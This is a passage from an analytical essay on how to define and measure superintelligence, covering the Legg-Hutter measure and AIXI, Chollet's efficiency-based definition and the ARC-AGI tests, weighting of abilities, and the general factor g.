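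The score describes a capacity, because it depends on what an agent would do in every environment, including those that nobody will build. It also separates intelligence from luck. In one example, someone offers you twenty $10 notes, one at a time. You get each note if you say yes and lose it if you say no. By the thirteenth note any sensible person says yes, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who accepts that one. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive. He does better in this environment, but his way of choosing would do worse in most of the simpler ones.

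Legg and Hutter care about what an agent can do, regardless of how it does it, so they accept that an impossibly large table of stored answers could get the same score as a clever program that behaved identically. A printed sheet of 500 multiplications has no answer for a 501st, but a table that covered every environment would have no such gap.

### The ideal agent

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described before he and Legg proposed the measure. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is and gives each a starting probability based on the same weights, 2^(−K). After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted it well and lowers the probability of the rest. It then considers every possible course of future actions and responses, calculates the average reward each plan would bring across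 all the hypotheses, and takes the first action of the best plan.

AIXI needs no separate instructions about when to explore. As Genewein and colleagues explain, it tries an unfamiliar action if what it might learn would probably increase its later reward, and it stops once it is certain enough. In the coin game, it would keep revising its estimate of the bias as long as a better estimate might change its guess.

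AIXI is the best agent on average, but not in every environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, which starts out knowing nothing about roads. Google's system starts out knowing a lot about them, though it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. A fairer comparison would give AIXI the same training data, as Genewein and colleagues recommend for comparisons with trained language models. A specialized system may still do better on a particular set of tests, but AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it eventually as the set broadens.

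No computer, however fast, can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in every case. To be sure that a 40-bit program is the shortest description of some environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running after a billion years, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine which of them will ever finish. A search can therefore find shorter and shorter descriptions, but in general we can't know when it has found the shortest. AIXI also doesn't account for the computing resources it uses.

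AIXI is incomputable but considers only computable environments, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains AIXI or another agent like it. Genewein and colleagues cite recent work that extends the theory to agents that are part of their world and share it with other agents.

### The choice of reference machine

The score depends on K, and K depends on the reference machine. Another machine might need 10 bits to describe environment A and only 3 to describe C:

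| Environment | K on the original machine | Weight | K on the other machine | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.125 | 10 | 0.001 |
| B | 5 | 0.031 | 5 | 0.031 |
| C | 10 | 0.001 | 3 | 0.125 |

The agent that succeeds only in A now scores about 0.001, and the agent that succeeds in B and C scores about 0.156, so their ranking has reversed even though neither agent has changed.

The usual reply is that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other using an interpreter, a program that translates between them. Changing the machine therefore adds at most the length of the interpreter to any K. An extra 100 bits hardly matter when the shortest description of something has a million, but they can change a weight by a factor of 2^100. In the example, a difference of 7 bits reversed the order. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change with the machine, though they expected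 the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the choice of reference machine can affect scores as much as we like. Whatever action AIXI would choose first, we can design an environment in which that action brings zero reward forever and any other first action brings full reward forever. If we then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. They also prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close as we like to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

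A bad machine can also ruin AIXI's behavior if AIXI uses it to set its starting probabilities. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that makes it seem very probable that any departure from a certain routine leads to zero reward forever. As long as the routine brings in some reward, AIXI never risks departing from it, and so never discovers that the punishment doesn't exist. The choice of machine does more harm here than in pure prediction because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, whereas someone who forecasts the weather with bad assumptions sees the weather anyway and can correct them.

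These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that we should regard them as unnatural. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal is to accept only machines that can simulate a standard machine, and be simulated by it, using short interpreters, but then someone has to choose the standard. This rule might not even exclude much, because the machine that traps AIXI in a routine can need as few as 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard by giving each machine a probability based on how easily the others simulate it, but no stable set of probabilities exists.

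The proofs show that mathematics alone doesn't rank agents, but they leave open whether sensible reference machines would produce different rankings in the cases that matter. To rate Deep Blue above a versatile adviser, someone would have to build a preference for chess into the reference machine, and everyone else could see that they had done so.

### From the definition to a test

Nobody can calculate intelligence as Legg and Hutter define it, but they defend their definition by comparing it to that of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, and nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they instead defined it as a sequence that passes ten particular tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed all ten. Legg and Hutter think we should define intelligence as well as we can and then keep improving the tests.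 This seems right for stating what intelligence is, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to detect superintelligence.

For a test, they suggest generating environments at random, trying the agent in each and weighting the results by complexity. K would have to give way to something computable, such as a quantity the mathematician Leonid Levin proposed in 1973:

Kt = (length of the program in bits) + log₂(number of steps it takes to run)

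Because Kt also counts running time, a search for the lowest value can ignore programs that run forever. A general search method takes at most about 2^Kt steps to find the rule behind some data, so each extra bit of Kt doubles that maximum.

Hernández-Orallo had already used Kt in the C-test, which he and a colleague published in 1998. People or machines taking the test continue series of letters. One of the easier series is a, d, g, j, which has the answer m and a complexity of 9. Every series must have a single defensible answer. For example, a, b, b, c, c does not qualify because the next letter could be c, if the rule is "the nth letter n times", or d, if the rule is "one a, then each letter twice".

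*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) revives the test with a language model as the reference machine. The programs are prompts in ordinary language, and a prompt counts as more complex the less probable its words are under the model, given the series so far. One series begins with Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro. The rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", so Albania comes next. A bare-bones computer would need a program that included the map, but five words are enough for a language model because it already contains a good deal of human culture. Hernández-Orallo openly picks a machine for which roughly the same things are simple as for people, rather than looking for a natural one.

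This approach also goes some way toward testing machines beyond the human level. The tester generates the series from a rule, so the answer is known even if nobody could have worked it out. A fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, was enough to certify items. Hernández-Orallo gave them to twelve language models, which did worse as Kt increased (rank correlation −0.79). The abilities he estimated for the models mostly agreed with the Epoch Capabilities Index (0.76). He could still certify items that were too hard for the strongest model, over a range of about 190 bits.

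A scale in bits gives "greatly exceeds" a definite size, which percentiles can't do. But Kt sets only an upper limit on difficulty, so an item with a shortcut that the tester missed will be easier than its rating. The test also covers only finding patterns in series. Legg and Hutter's main criticism of the original C-test was that it covers only passive environments, in which nothing the agent does affects what it observes next. A machine could therefore lead by 100 bits and still be very bad at interactive tasks such as running a shop.

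### Why simple environments count for more

Legg and Hutter note that short programs contribute by far the most to the total score. If the shortest description of an environment has 1,000 bits, complete success there adds at most 2^(−1000) to the score, a decimal point followed by about 300 zeros before the first nonzero digit. The task of finding a cure for a disease would presumably take far more than 1,000 bits to describe. The measure therefore seems to give almost no weight to the problems people want a superintelligence to solve.

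An environment with a short description can still be extremely hard. A program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible continuation is quite short, although it would need longer than the age of the universe to choose a move. A program that imitates a mediocre club player, with his habits and blunders, is much longer. Since K ignores running time, the perfect opponent counts for more than the mediocre one, even though hardly anyone could hold it to a draw.

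This doesn't fully answer the objection. Two agents that did equally well on every task with a short description would have almost identical scores, even if only one of them could cure diseases. The formula would still rank them correctly, but we would learn very little from the size of the difference. Genewein and colleagues assume a significant difference in score between AGI and superintelligence. With the original weights, that difference might appear only after hundreds of decimal places.

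Dominitz and Manski dispute the reason for the weights. They find "simplicity" too vague to rely on, and they know of no serious basis for believing that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. They say scientists find simplicity and complexity together, as when particles form galaxies and molecules form mammals.

This objection has a partial mathematical answer. Only finitely many environments have descriptions shorter than any given length. If the weights have a finite total, then for any amount of weight, however small, there is a length beyond which the environments together have less than that amount. Any workable set of weights must therefore eventually favor simplicity. But the argument doesn't determine what that length is, or require the weight to halve with each additional bit. One could put most of the weight on environments with descriptions of around a million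 bits. Dominitz and Manski are right that the particular weights in the formula express an assumption, and Occam's razor is too loose to justify them exactly.

Without weights, every method would get the same score. David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem states that all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same. Suppose an agent has seen ten 1s in a row and must guess whether the next digit is 0 or 1. If all sequences are equally likely, both digits are equally likely to come next, so guessing "the same again" is no better than tossing a coin. This is true whatever the agent has seen. Some critics concluded that universal intelligence is impossible.

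Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem applies only when all environments have equal weight, and their measure weights them unequally. They acknowledge that some other theorem might limit what computable agents can score, but they knew of none. The reply is correct. But if no agent is better than another until we favor some environments, then general capacity is always relative to a view about which environments are likely or important.

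### Whether the range is too wide

Chen (2026) argues in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that the definition covers too much. Chen treats it as one of several that equate intelligence with adapting to environments. By that standard, very simple creatures would count as intelligent, such as viruses that infect several species, or tardigrades, tiny animals that survive freezing and high pressure. Chen adds that adaptation is a response to present conditions, so the definition undervalues planning for the future.

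These points are stronger objections to the informal sentence than to the formula. A tardigrade copes with a few harsh environments, but there is no reason to expect it to detect a biased coin. It would probably score little better than an agent that acts at random, which seems about right. The formula also does reward planning, as the slide game shows. Chen has a better objection, and is right about it, in the old problem of who picks the tasks. Nobody can try an agent in every environment, so any actual test uses a selection, which may not resemble the world where the agent will work.

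Chen proposes to define intelligence instead as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". This excludes a weather forecasting system, which predicts but doesn't benefit. However, a farmer may predict the olive harvest and profit from it, yet be hopeless at predicting what his children will do. To compare him with someone who has the opposite strengths, we have to decide how much each sort of prediction counts, so this definition also needs weights.

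### What is left to choose

The weights matter because no machine can do at least as well as its rivals in every environment, as Leike and Hutter prove. Whenever two agents would act differently in the same situation, some computable environment leads them to that situation, then gives full reward forever to one and nothing to the other. We can always design this environment to favor the agent that is worse at everything else.

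This result implies that if the domains in Bostrom's definition included every computable task, no intellect could exceed humans in all of them. The word "virtually" is therefore a substantive qualification, and the definition needs some limit such as "of interest".

Legg and Hutter now use their own measure cautiously in *From AGI to ASI*, which they wrote with Genewein and others. They say that they don't mean it literally, and use it to support their view of intelligence as a continuum that extends to AIXI. For anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad, they suggest limiting the range to tasks of "current and future human interest". A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI, so they also mention a softer one that would work through probabilities.

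A limit of this kind would make the score depend more on curing diseases and less on guessing coins. It would also bring back the disagreements that the formula was meant to avoid, since people have different interests and nobody knows what future people will want. The formula still makes those disagreements easier to locate, because someone who rejects a ranking can say which weights they would change, and others can check whether the change would reverse it. The versatile adviser ranks above Deep Blue under nearly any weights that people would seriously propose. Her rank relative to a machine that proves great theorems but gives terrible advice about brothers depends on the weights given to theorems and advice.

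## Capacity as efficiency in learning new tasks

Legg and Hutter would give an agent the same score whether it worked out its actions or looked them up in an impossibly large table. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that such a table has no intelligence, however good its answers are, because intelligence is the process by which a system acquires skills. In his view, the most intelligent system is the one that acquires the most skill from the least knowledge and practice.

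### How to buy skill

Skill at chess is a sign of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must be good at learning and could probably have learned other difficult things. We can't infer this about Deep Blue, because its engineers built in most of what it needed. Chollet says the intelligence such programs display is their engineers' own.

Training data can also produce skill without much intelligence. Suppose a program stores millions of situations from a video game, with a good action for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the action. The program hardly learns anything, but its owners can make it play as well as they like, as long as the game can supply more examples. It will be no better at learning the next game. Chollet calls this "buying" skill, and cites OpenAI Five, a program that practiced the team game Dota 2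 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, draws a related contrast between two ways of building capable machines. In the task-based approach, developers optimize a system for each task. In the generalization-based approach, a system uses what it learned from other tasks to handle new ones with little or no specific training. For example, the language model GPT-2 learned only to predict the next word and then set records on several other language tasks. Ngo regards the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, because the boundaries between tasks are partly arbitrary. A program that practices Go against itself and then plays people could be described as either repeating a task or generalizing to a new one.

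Ngo expects the task-based approach to work well wherever data is plentiful, as in driving. He expects it to struggle with running a company, because each decision depends on the industry, the staff, the competitors and the government, and nobody can simulate all of that. There have also been far too few chief executives for a machine to learn from them as OpenAI Five learned from its games. A machine that did the job superbly would have to rely mostly on skills it had learned from other tasks, as people do. Many of the problems that people hope a superintelligence will solve are like this and haven't been posed yet, so nobody can train a machine on them in advance.

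### Chollet's formula

Chollet corrects for bought skill by dividing by what the system was given:

score on a task = skill × difficulty of generalization / (priors + experience)

He multiplies this by the value we place on the skill and by the probability that training produces it, then averages over a chosen range of tasks. He expresses priors, experience and difficulty as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task, so his formula relies on Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's does.

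Priors are the part of that program that the system starts with. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a built-in encyclopedia of birds adds almost nothing to a system's priors for chess. Experience is the part that the system gets from training, counting only information that is relevant and new to it. If a fast learner has absorbed everything it needs after ten lessons, the next ninety add nothing to its experience, but all hundred count for a slower learner that needs them.

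The difficulty of generalization is harder to grasp. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner has to label points on a line, and sees in training that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The simplest rule that fits is "true if above 0", but this fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A learner that had kept both old points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, though its program is longer. The difficulty is the fraction of the solution that is still missing when we have the simplest program that fits the training, plus whatever the system knew at the start. (The example doesn't refute Occam's razor, since −0.1 could just as easily have been false. It illustrates the risk of throwing away old data that may matter later.)

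Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and two learners both start with 200 of those bits. The slow learner takes in another 300 from training, and the simplest program that fits its training lacks 500 bits of the solution. If we leave out skill and value, its score is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The quick learner reaches the same skill after taking in only 50 bits, and the simplest program that fits its training lacks 750. Its score is 0.75 / (0.2 + 0.05) = 3. An agent that starts with a complete table of answers scores about zero, because it has nothing left to generalize.

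Nobody can calculate this formula either, and someone has to choose the range of tasks and their values. Chollet accepts that, and thinks we can only measure intelligence relative to some range of tasks. He picks the tasks that matter to people, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale for all agents. He also says his definition is meant to guide research, and others may be valid for other purposes.

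### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to hold priors and experience roughly equal, so that differences in score would reflect efficiency. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of colored grids. In each pair, the second grid is the first one changed by an unstated rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker gets a new first grid and has to draw the second exactly. Every puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 puzzles private so that developers couldn't prepare for them. The puzzles assume only what some psychologists think people know innately: that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and a little about numbers and geometry.

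These precautions don't control for the knowledge of a language model trained on much of what people have written. Chollet wrote that nobody should use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes, but companies now routinely do. A high score is good evidence that a model can solve puzzles it hasn't seen, but it doesn't measure how efficiently the model acquired that ability from all its training.

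The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of small games. The player sees a grid and a list of permitted actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by experiment. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people needed when they first played the game (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A system gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as those people.

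The best verified score was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the alternative also preserves its internal reasoning between requests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores that the foundation behind the tests announced in December. The table combines them with the September scores.

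| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The title of Constantin's (2026) article, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness with the higher score. That would be fair if the harness contained the rules of the games, but it mainly keeps the model from losing its earlier reasoning. A person who forgot everything after each move except a few notes would also do badly. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but the higher score is probably a better measure of the model's capacity.

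Some harnesses contribute much more. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games, up from 13% without it. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) attributes a top-ranked entry's results to many design and training choices rather than to any one component. Chollet counts knowledge about a task as a prior, but methods of learning as part of intelligence. By that rule, the model and harness together are more intelligent than the model alone, though Chollet admits that the line between knowledge and method is partly subjective.

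In 2019 Chollet thought the deep-learning systems of the time generalized little better than the program that copies the nearest stored example, though he allowed that later systems might do better. Scores near 100% on unpublished games are strong evidence that they now do, but weaker evidence of general intelligence. Aguilera Briones objects that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles. A model that works out a strange game in a few dozen moves might still need years to learn how to run a shop.

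A further problem for measuring superintelligence is that the scale stops at human efficiency. A system that needed a tenth as many actions as people would score 100%, the same as one that equaled them. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, but a harder test won't measure how far a system surpasses people if its scale also stops at the human level.

### Counting other resources

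Chollet's formula counts information, though he mentions that one could also count computing, time, energy or risk. Yudkowsky had already defined intelligence in 2008 as efficient cross-domain optimization, or the power to steer events toward preferred outcomes in many domains, divided by the resources used, whatever their kind.

He measures that power in bits. He ranks all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, finds the share at least as good as the one it achieved, and counts how many times the whole range must be halved to reach that share. If a delivery company has 1,024 possible routes and its program finds the best one, the program has 10 bits of optimization power, since 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. A program that tried every route would have the same 10 bits, but would score far lower per unit of computing than one that found the best route after trying only a few.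 AIXI, which needs unlimited computing, would score zero per unit of computing.

The ARC tests partly reflect the same idea. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

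Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, adapt Chollet's idea to machines that surpass people. They begin by arguing that human intelligence is not general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program. We consider him good because we compare him with other people. Chollet similarly notes that people are very good at finding a short route through points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

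Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have objected that the brain is general in another sense, since it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both claims may be true, but the second matters more for defining superintelligence, since no machine could exceed people who had unlimited time and memory.

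Goldfeder and colleagues therefore propose replacing AGI as a goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has this kind of intelligence if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They agree with Chollet that learning is important but reject his human benchmark, since a system that improves by playing against itself doesn't have to imitate people or stop at their level.

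They use this to argue for specialization, saying that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the one that folds our laundry. With limited resources, a specialist should beat a system that has to do both. But they allow that a broad system could keep up by sending each task to a specialized part, and Bostrom's definition already lets a superintelligence have many parts, so the argument is mostly about how to build a superintelligence. The argument also looks weaker as general-purpose models improve. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had finished a Pokémon game and solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

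Superhuman adaptable intelligence differs from Bostrom's definition mainly in being about what a system can learn to do, rather than what it can do. It covers at least as many tasks as Bostrom's "virtually all domains of interest". Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't defined which tasks are useful, just as Bostrom's definition leaves open which domains are "of interest". Their definition also sets no time limit, so a machine that needed 1,000 years to learn each task would qualify, though it would do very badly on their measure of speed.

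Speed also differs from Chollet's efficiency. If a computer could run 45,000 years of Dota 2 in an afternoon, a program like Five would learn very quickly but very inefficiently. The difference matters less outside simulations. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however fast the machine is, so the only way to learn faster is to learn more from each patient.

### A veteran and an apprentice

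A hypothetical machine, the veteran, has mastered 1,000 tasks but needs a year to learn another. A second, the apprentice, has mastered only 10 but can master any new one in an hour. Mastering a task here means far outperforming the best human experts at it, and neither machine forgets anything.

| Definition | Which ranks higher | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's, read as present performance | The veteran | It exceeds people in more domains today |
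| Morris and colleagues' levels | The veteran, on most test lists | It has probably mastered more of the tasks tested |
| The Legg-Hutter measure | Probably the apprentice | It can earn reward in almost any environment that leaves time to learn |
| Chollet's | The apprentice, if an hour gives it little data | Skills it was given don't count, only how efficiently it gains new ones |
| Yudkowsky's | Depends on their running costs | A quick learner might use far more computing |
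| Goldfeder and colleagues' | The apprentice | It adapts much faster |

If we read Bostrom's sentence as describing a capacity, the answer depends on when we need the result. Someone who wants a task done in the next ten minutes should choose the veteran if it knows the task, but someone who can wait until tomorrow should choose the apprentice. After 990 hours, or about six weeks of continuous study, the apprentice will also have mastered 1,000 tasks, while the veteran will probably still be working on its next one. A tester who counted only present skills would rank the apprentice far below the veteran until shortly before the apprentice overtook it.

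This is the best argument for adding efficiency to the broad-capacity definition. A list of present skills tells us little about a machine that can extend the list within hours. But the apprentice looks impressive because it can master any new skill, and because of what we took mastery to mean. Suppose a third machine could learn in an hour whatever a bright ten-year-old could learn, but nothing harder. It would learn just as quickly as the apprentice, but no one would call it a superintelligence.

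### Efficient but small

Real systems can be efficient and still achieve little. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model that Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half. It solved 44% of the puzzles in a public set from the first ARC version but only 7% in the second version. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that Case and Danger wrote without a neural network. It solved 13% of a public set from the second version at $0.000035 per puzzle. Both systems are impressive engineering, but neither could take over the adviser's work.

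A simple ratio can even rank such systems above far more powerful ones. Suppose a rule of thumb rules out half the options in many different fields, which is 1 bit of optimization, and uses a thousandth of a unit of computing each time. It scores 1,000 bits per unit. Another machine uses 1,000 units to find the one molecule in a trillion that cures a disease, which is about 40 bits, so it scores 0.04 bits per unit. Yudkowsky's requirement that the power work across domains doesn't change this ranking, because the rule of thumb works in many domains too.

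Chollet guards against this by comparing systems only at a fixed level of skill that all of them can reach. He uses "potential" to mean the highest skill a system can reach, and says that comparing potentials is not comparing intelligence. That may be a sensible way to use the word "intelligence", but a superintelligence needs great potential. We could require enough skill to find the cure, and the rule of thumb would then score zero because no amount of training would get it there. But then the required level of skill would have the same role as "greatly exceeds" in Bostrom's definition, and efficiency would only rank the systems that reach that level.

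A system can also achieve a great deal while learning inefficiently. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, when it scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness was partly responsible for the low score, since OpenAI tripled it by preserving the model's reasoning and condensing long histories. Even then, the model was still much slower than people at learning simple games. Such inefficiency need not make a system's results less useful, since a cure would help patients just as much if the system needed a vast amount of training data to find it.

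Efficient learning matters when data is scarce. No finite machine can store the answers to every problem that might come up, so a superintelligence would have to learn some of what it needs while working on a problem. An inefficient learner with enough computing power could succeed on a common disease, where it might have the records of millions of patients, but it might fail on a disease with forty known patients, however much computing power it had.

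## Whether general capacity is a single quantity

The veteran and the apprentice ranked differently under different definitions, which raises doubt about whether machines can be ranked by intelligence at all. People who call one machine more intelligent than another usually treat intelligence like height, where of any two people, either one is taller or they are equally tall. But a van carries more than a sports car and is slower, and neither is simply the better vehicle. If intelligence is like that, there may be no fact about which of two machines is more intelligent.

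Chilson and Schwitzgebel use "linear model" to mean the assumption that all intelligent beings fall, at least roughly, on one scale. They find it in Bostrom's 2014 book, where a machine passes the human level, then the combined level of all humanity, and later a level vastly above that. Predictions of an intelligence explosion often rely on it too, since a graph of exponential growth needs some quantity on its vertical axis. Ranking beings by intelligence wouldn't supply that quantity, just as the finishing order of a race doesn't show whether the winner was twice as fast as the runner-up. Anyone who expects intelligence to double therefore also needs a unit.

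### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel first object to using the human level as a benchmark. They say it shifts, because people treated mastery of chess as a pinnacle of intellect until machines achieved it. They also call it arguably unprincipled, since apes presumably have general intelligence although they can't spell, and a dolphin could fault people for being unable to communicate by echolocation. Neither objection weakens Bostrom's definition much. We can keep the standard from shifting by setting it in advance. And a definition limited to domains "of interest" can reasonably favor human interests if its purpose is to identify machines that could replace or overpower us.

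Their third complaint, that the human level is vague, is more serious. To place a machine above or below people overall, we would have to sort tasks into types, weight each type, and combine the results into one number. One such model might give a machine an intelligence of 3.56, but another, about as plausible, would give a very different number.

One proposal is to think of intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and to accept that it has a vast number of dimensions. This is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition, without the weights that turn it into a score. A system can have more or less of this capacity in each kind of environment, but there is no principled way to combine these amounts into a single total.

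On this view, AI is likely to be a "strange intelligence", with a pattern of strengths and weaknesses unlike ours. Intelligence is "familiar" to the degree that it resembles typical human intelligence, so a dog's is more familiar than an octopus's. A system can also act much as we do while working very differently inside. Image classifiers, for example, recognize objects under a huge range of conditions but may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this error proves only that the classifier has a blind spot, whereas on the linear model it seems to prove that the classifier is nowhere near our level. They note that nobody takes optical illusions as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

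They also expect that machines will probably remain worse than people at some things, and so won't outperform us in virtually all intellectual tasks. This prediction doesn't follow from the rest of their argument, because a machine's abilities could be extremely uneven and still all be above the human level.

### Weights and dominance

The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose we score mathematics, law and dealing with people from 0 to 10. A machine gets 9, 9 and 2, and the versatile adviser gets 6, 6 and 6. With equal weights, the machine ranks higher, averaging 6.7 to the adviser's 6. If dealing with people has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, the machine's average drops to 4.8 and the adviser, still at 6, ranks higher.

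More generally, if w is the weight on dealing with people,

machine's score = 9 × (1 − w) + 2 × w = 9 − 7w

The machine is ahead when w is below 3/7, or about 43%. A tax office and a hospice would have good reasons to choose weights on opposite sides of that threshold.

The choice of weights also affects a prominent proposal for measuring AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides human-level intelligence into ten abilities taken from a leading psychological theory of human cognition, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, vision and long-term memory storage. Each ability counts for 10% of the AGI score, and 100% means matching a highly proficient, well-educated adult. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. If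 memory storage counted for half of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 32%.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the overall score could mislead. In their example, a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They recommend publishing the whole profile with the overall score. Their definition compares systems with a single educated adult, so even a score of 100% would not make a system superintelligent under Bostrom's 2014 definition, which they adopt.

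Sometimes, however, the weights don't matter. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so it has the higher total whatever positive weights we choose. Economists would say that its profile dominates GPT-4's. Dominance also doesn't require a common unit for mathematics and memory, since we only need to compare the models on each ability separately.

This suggests a reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel. If a superintelligence is ahead of people on every ability, it is ahead overall under any positive weighting of those abilities, and we can say so without placing all minds on one scale. We can't rank the van and the sports car, but a vehicle faster than the car and able to carry more than the van would be better than both at both jobs. Many pairs of systems would still be impossible to rank, but a definition of superintelligence only has to compare machines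 with people.

The reply is sound for a machine that is ahead in every domain, but Bostrom requires only "virtually all domains". Suppose a machine scores 9 on nineteen abilities and 2 on a twentieth, while people score 6 on all of them. Its weighted score is again 9 − 7w, where w is now the weight on the twentieth ability. Someone who gives that ability more than about 43% of the weight will rank people higher. Few people would give one ability in twenty that much weight, so nearly everyone would agree that the machine is ahead. The weighting problem returns with "virtually all", but it is mild if the exceptions are few and the lead elsewhere is large.

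Whether a machine exceeds people at "virtually all" abilities can depend on how we divide the abilities. Suppose it falls short on only one of 20, dealing with people. If a psychologist splits that ability into ten, such as negotiating, teaching and comforting the bereaved, the machine falls short on 10 of 29, which is too many for "virtually all" to be accurate. A weighted average of abilities assumes that strengths can make up for weaknesses, but superb mathematics won't help a machine run a company if it forgets every conversation overnight. For jobs that need several abilities together, the weakest one may limit the result, whatever its weight.

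### The general factor

The choice of weights would matter less if abilities tended to rise and fall together. If every machine were as good at everything else as it was at mathematics, any weights would produce the same ranking. Human abilities do rise and fall together to some extent. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general ability, g, to explain the pattern.

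Psychologists usually look for such a factor by finding the weighted total of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If all the tests are equally correlated, the share of the variation it captures is

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

where k is the number of tests and r is the correlation between any two. Five unrelated tests give 20%, since even a useless total captures something. If r is 0.5, five tests give 60%. For human test batteries the share is typically 40% to 60%, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Estimates of g from different batteries also agree closely, with correlations above 0.95, and g predicts job performance, education and health.

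These results don't show that people have one general capacity that causes them to do well. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that each test draws on many small mental processes. Tests that share some of these processes will be correlated even if no single process is used in every test. Abilities may also help each other develop, as when a child who reads well learns more words and then finds arithmetic problems easier to follow. Krakauer therefore distinguishes g as a statistical summary, which is well established, from g as a cause, which is still disputed.

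The factor describes how people differ, so an ability that nearly everyone has adds almost nothing to it. For example, most adults can see at a glance which of two cups is in front of the other, so a test of this would hardly separate them. This further limit matters more for machines, because a machine could lack that ability and still do brilliantly on the tests that separate people.

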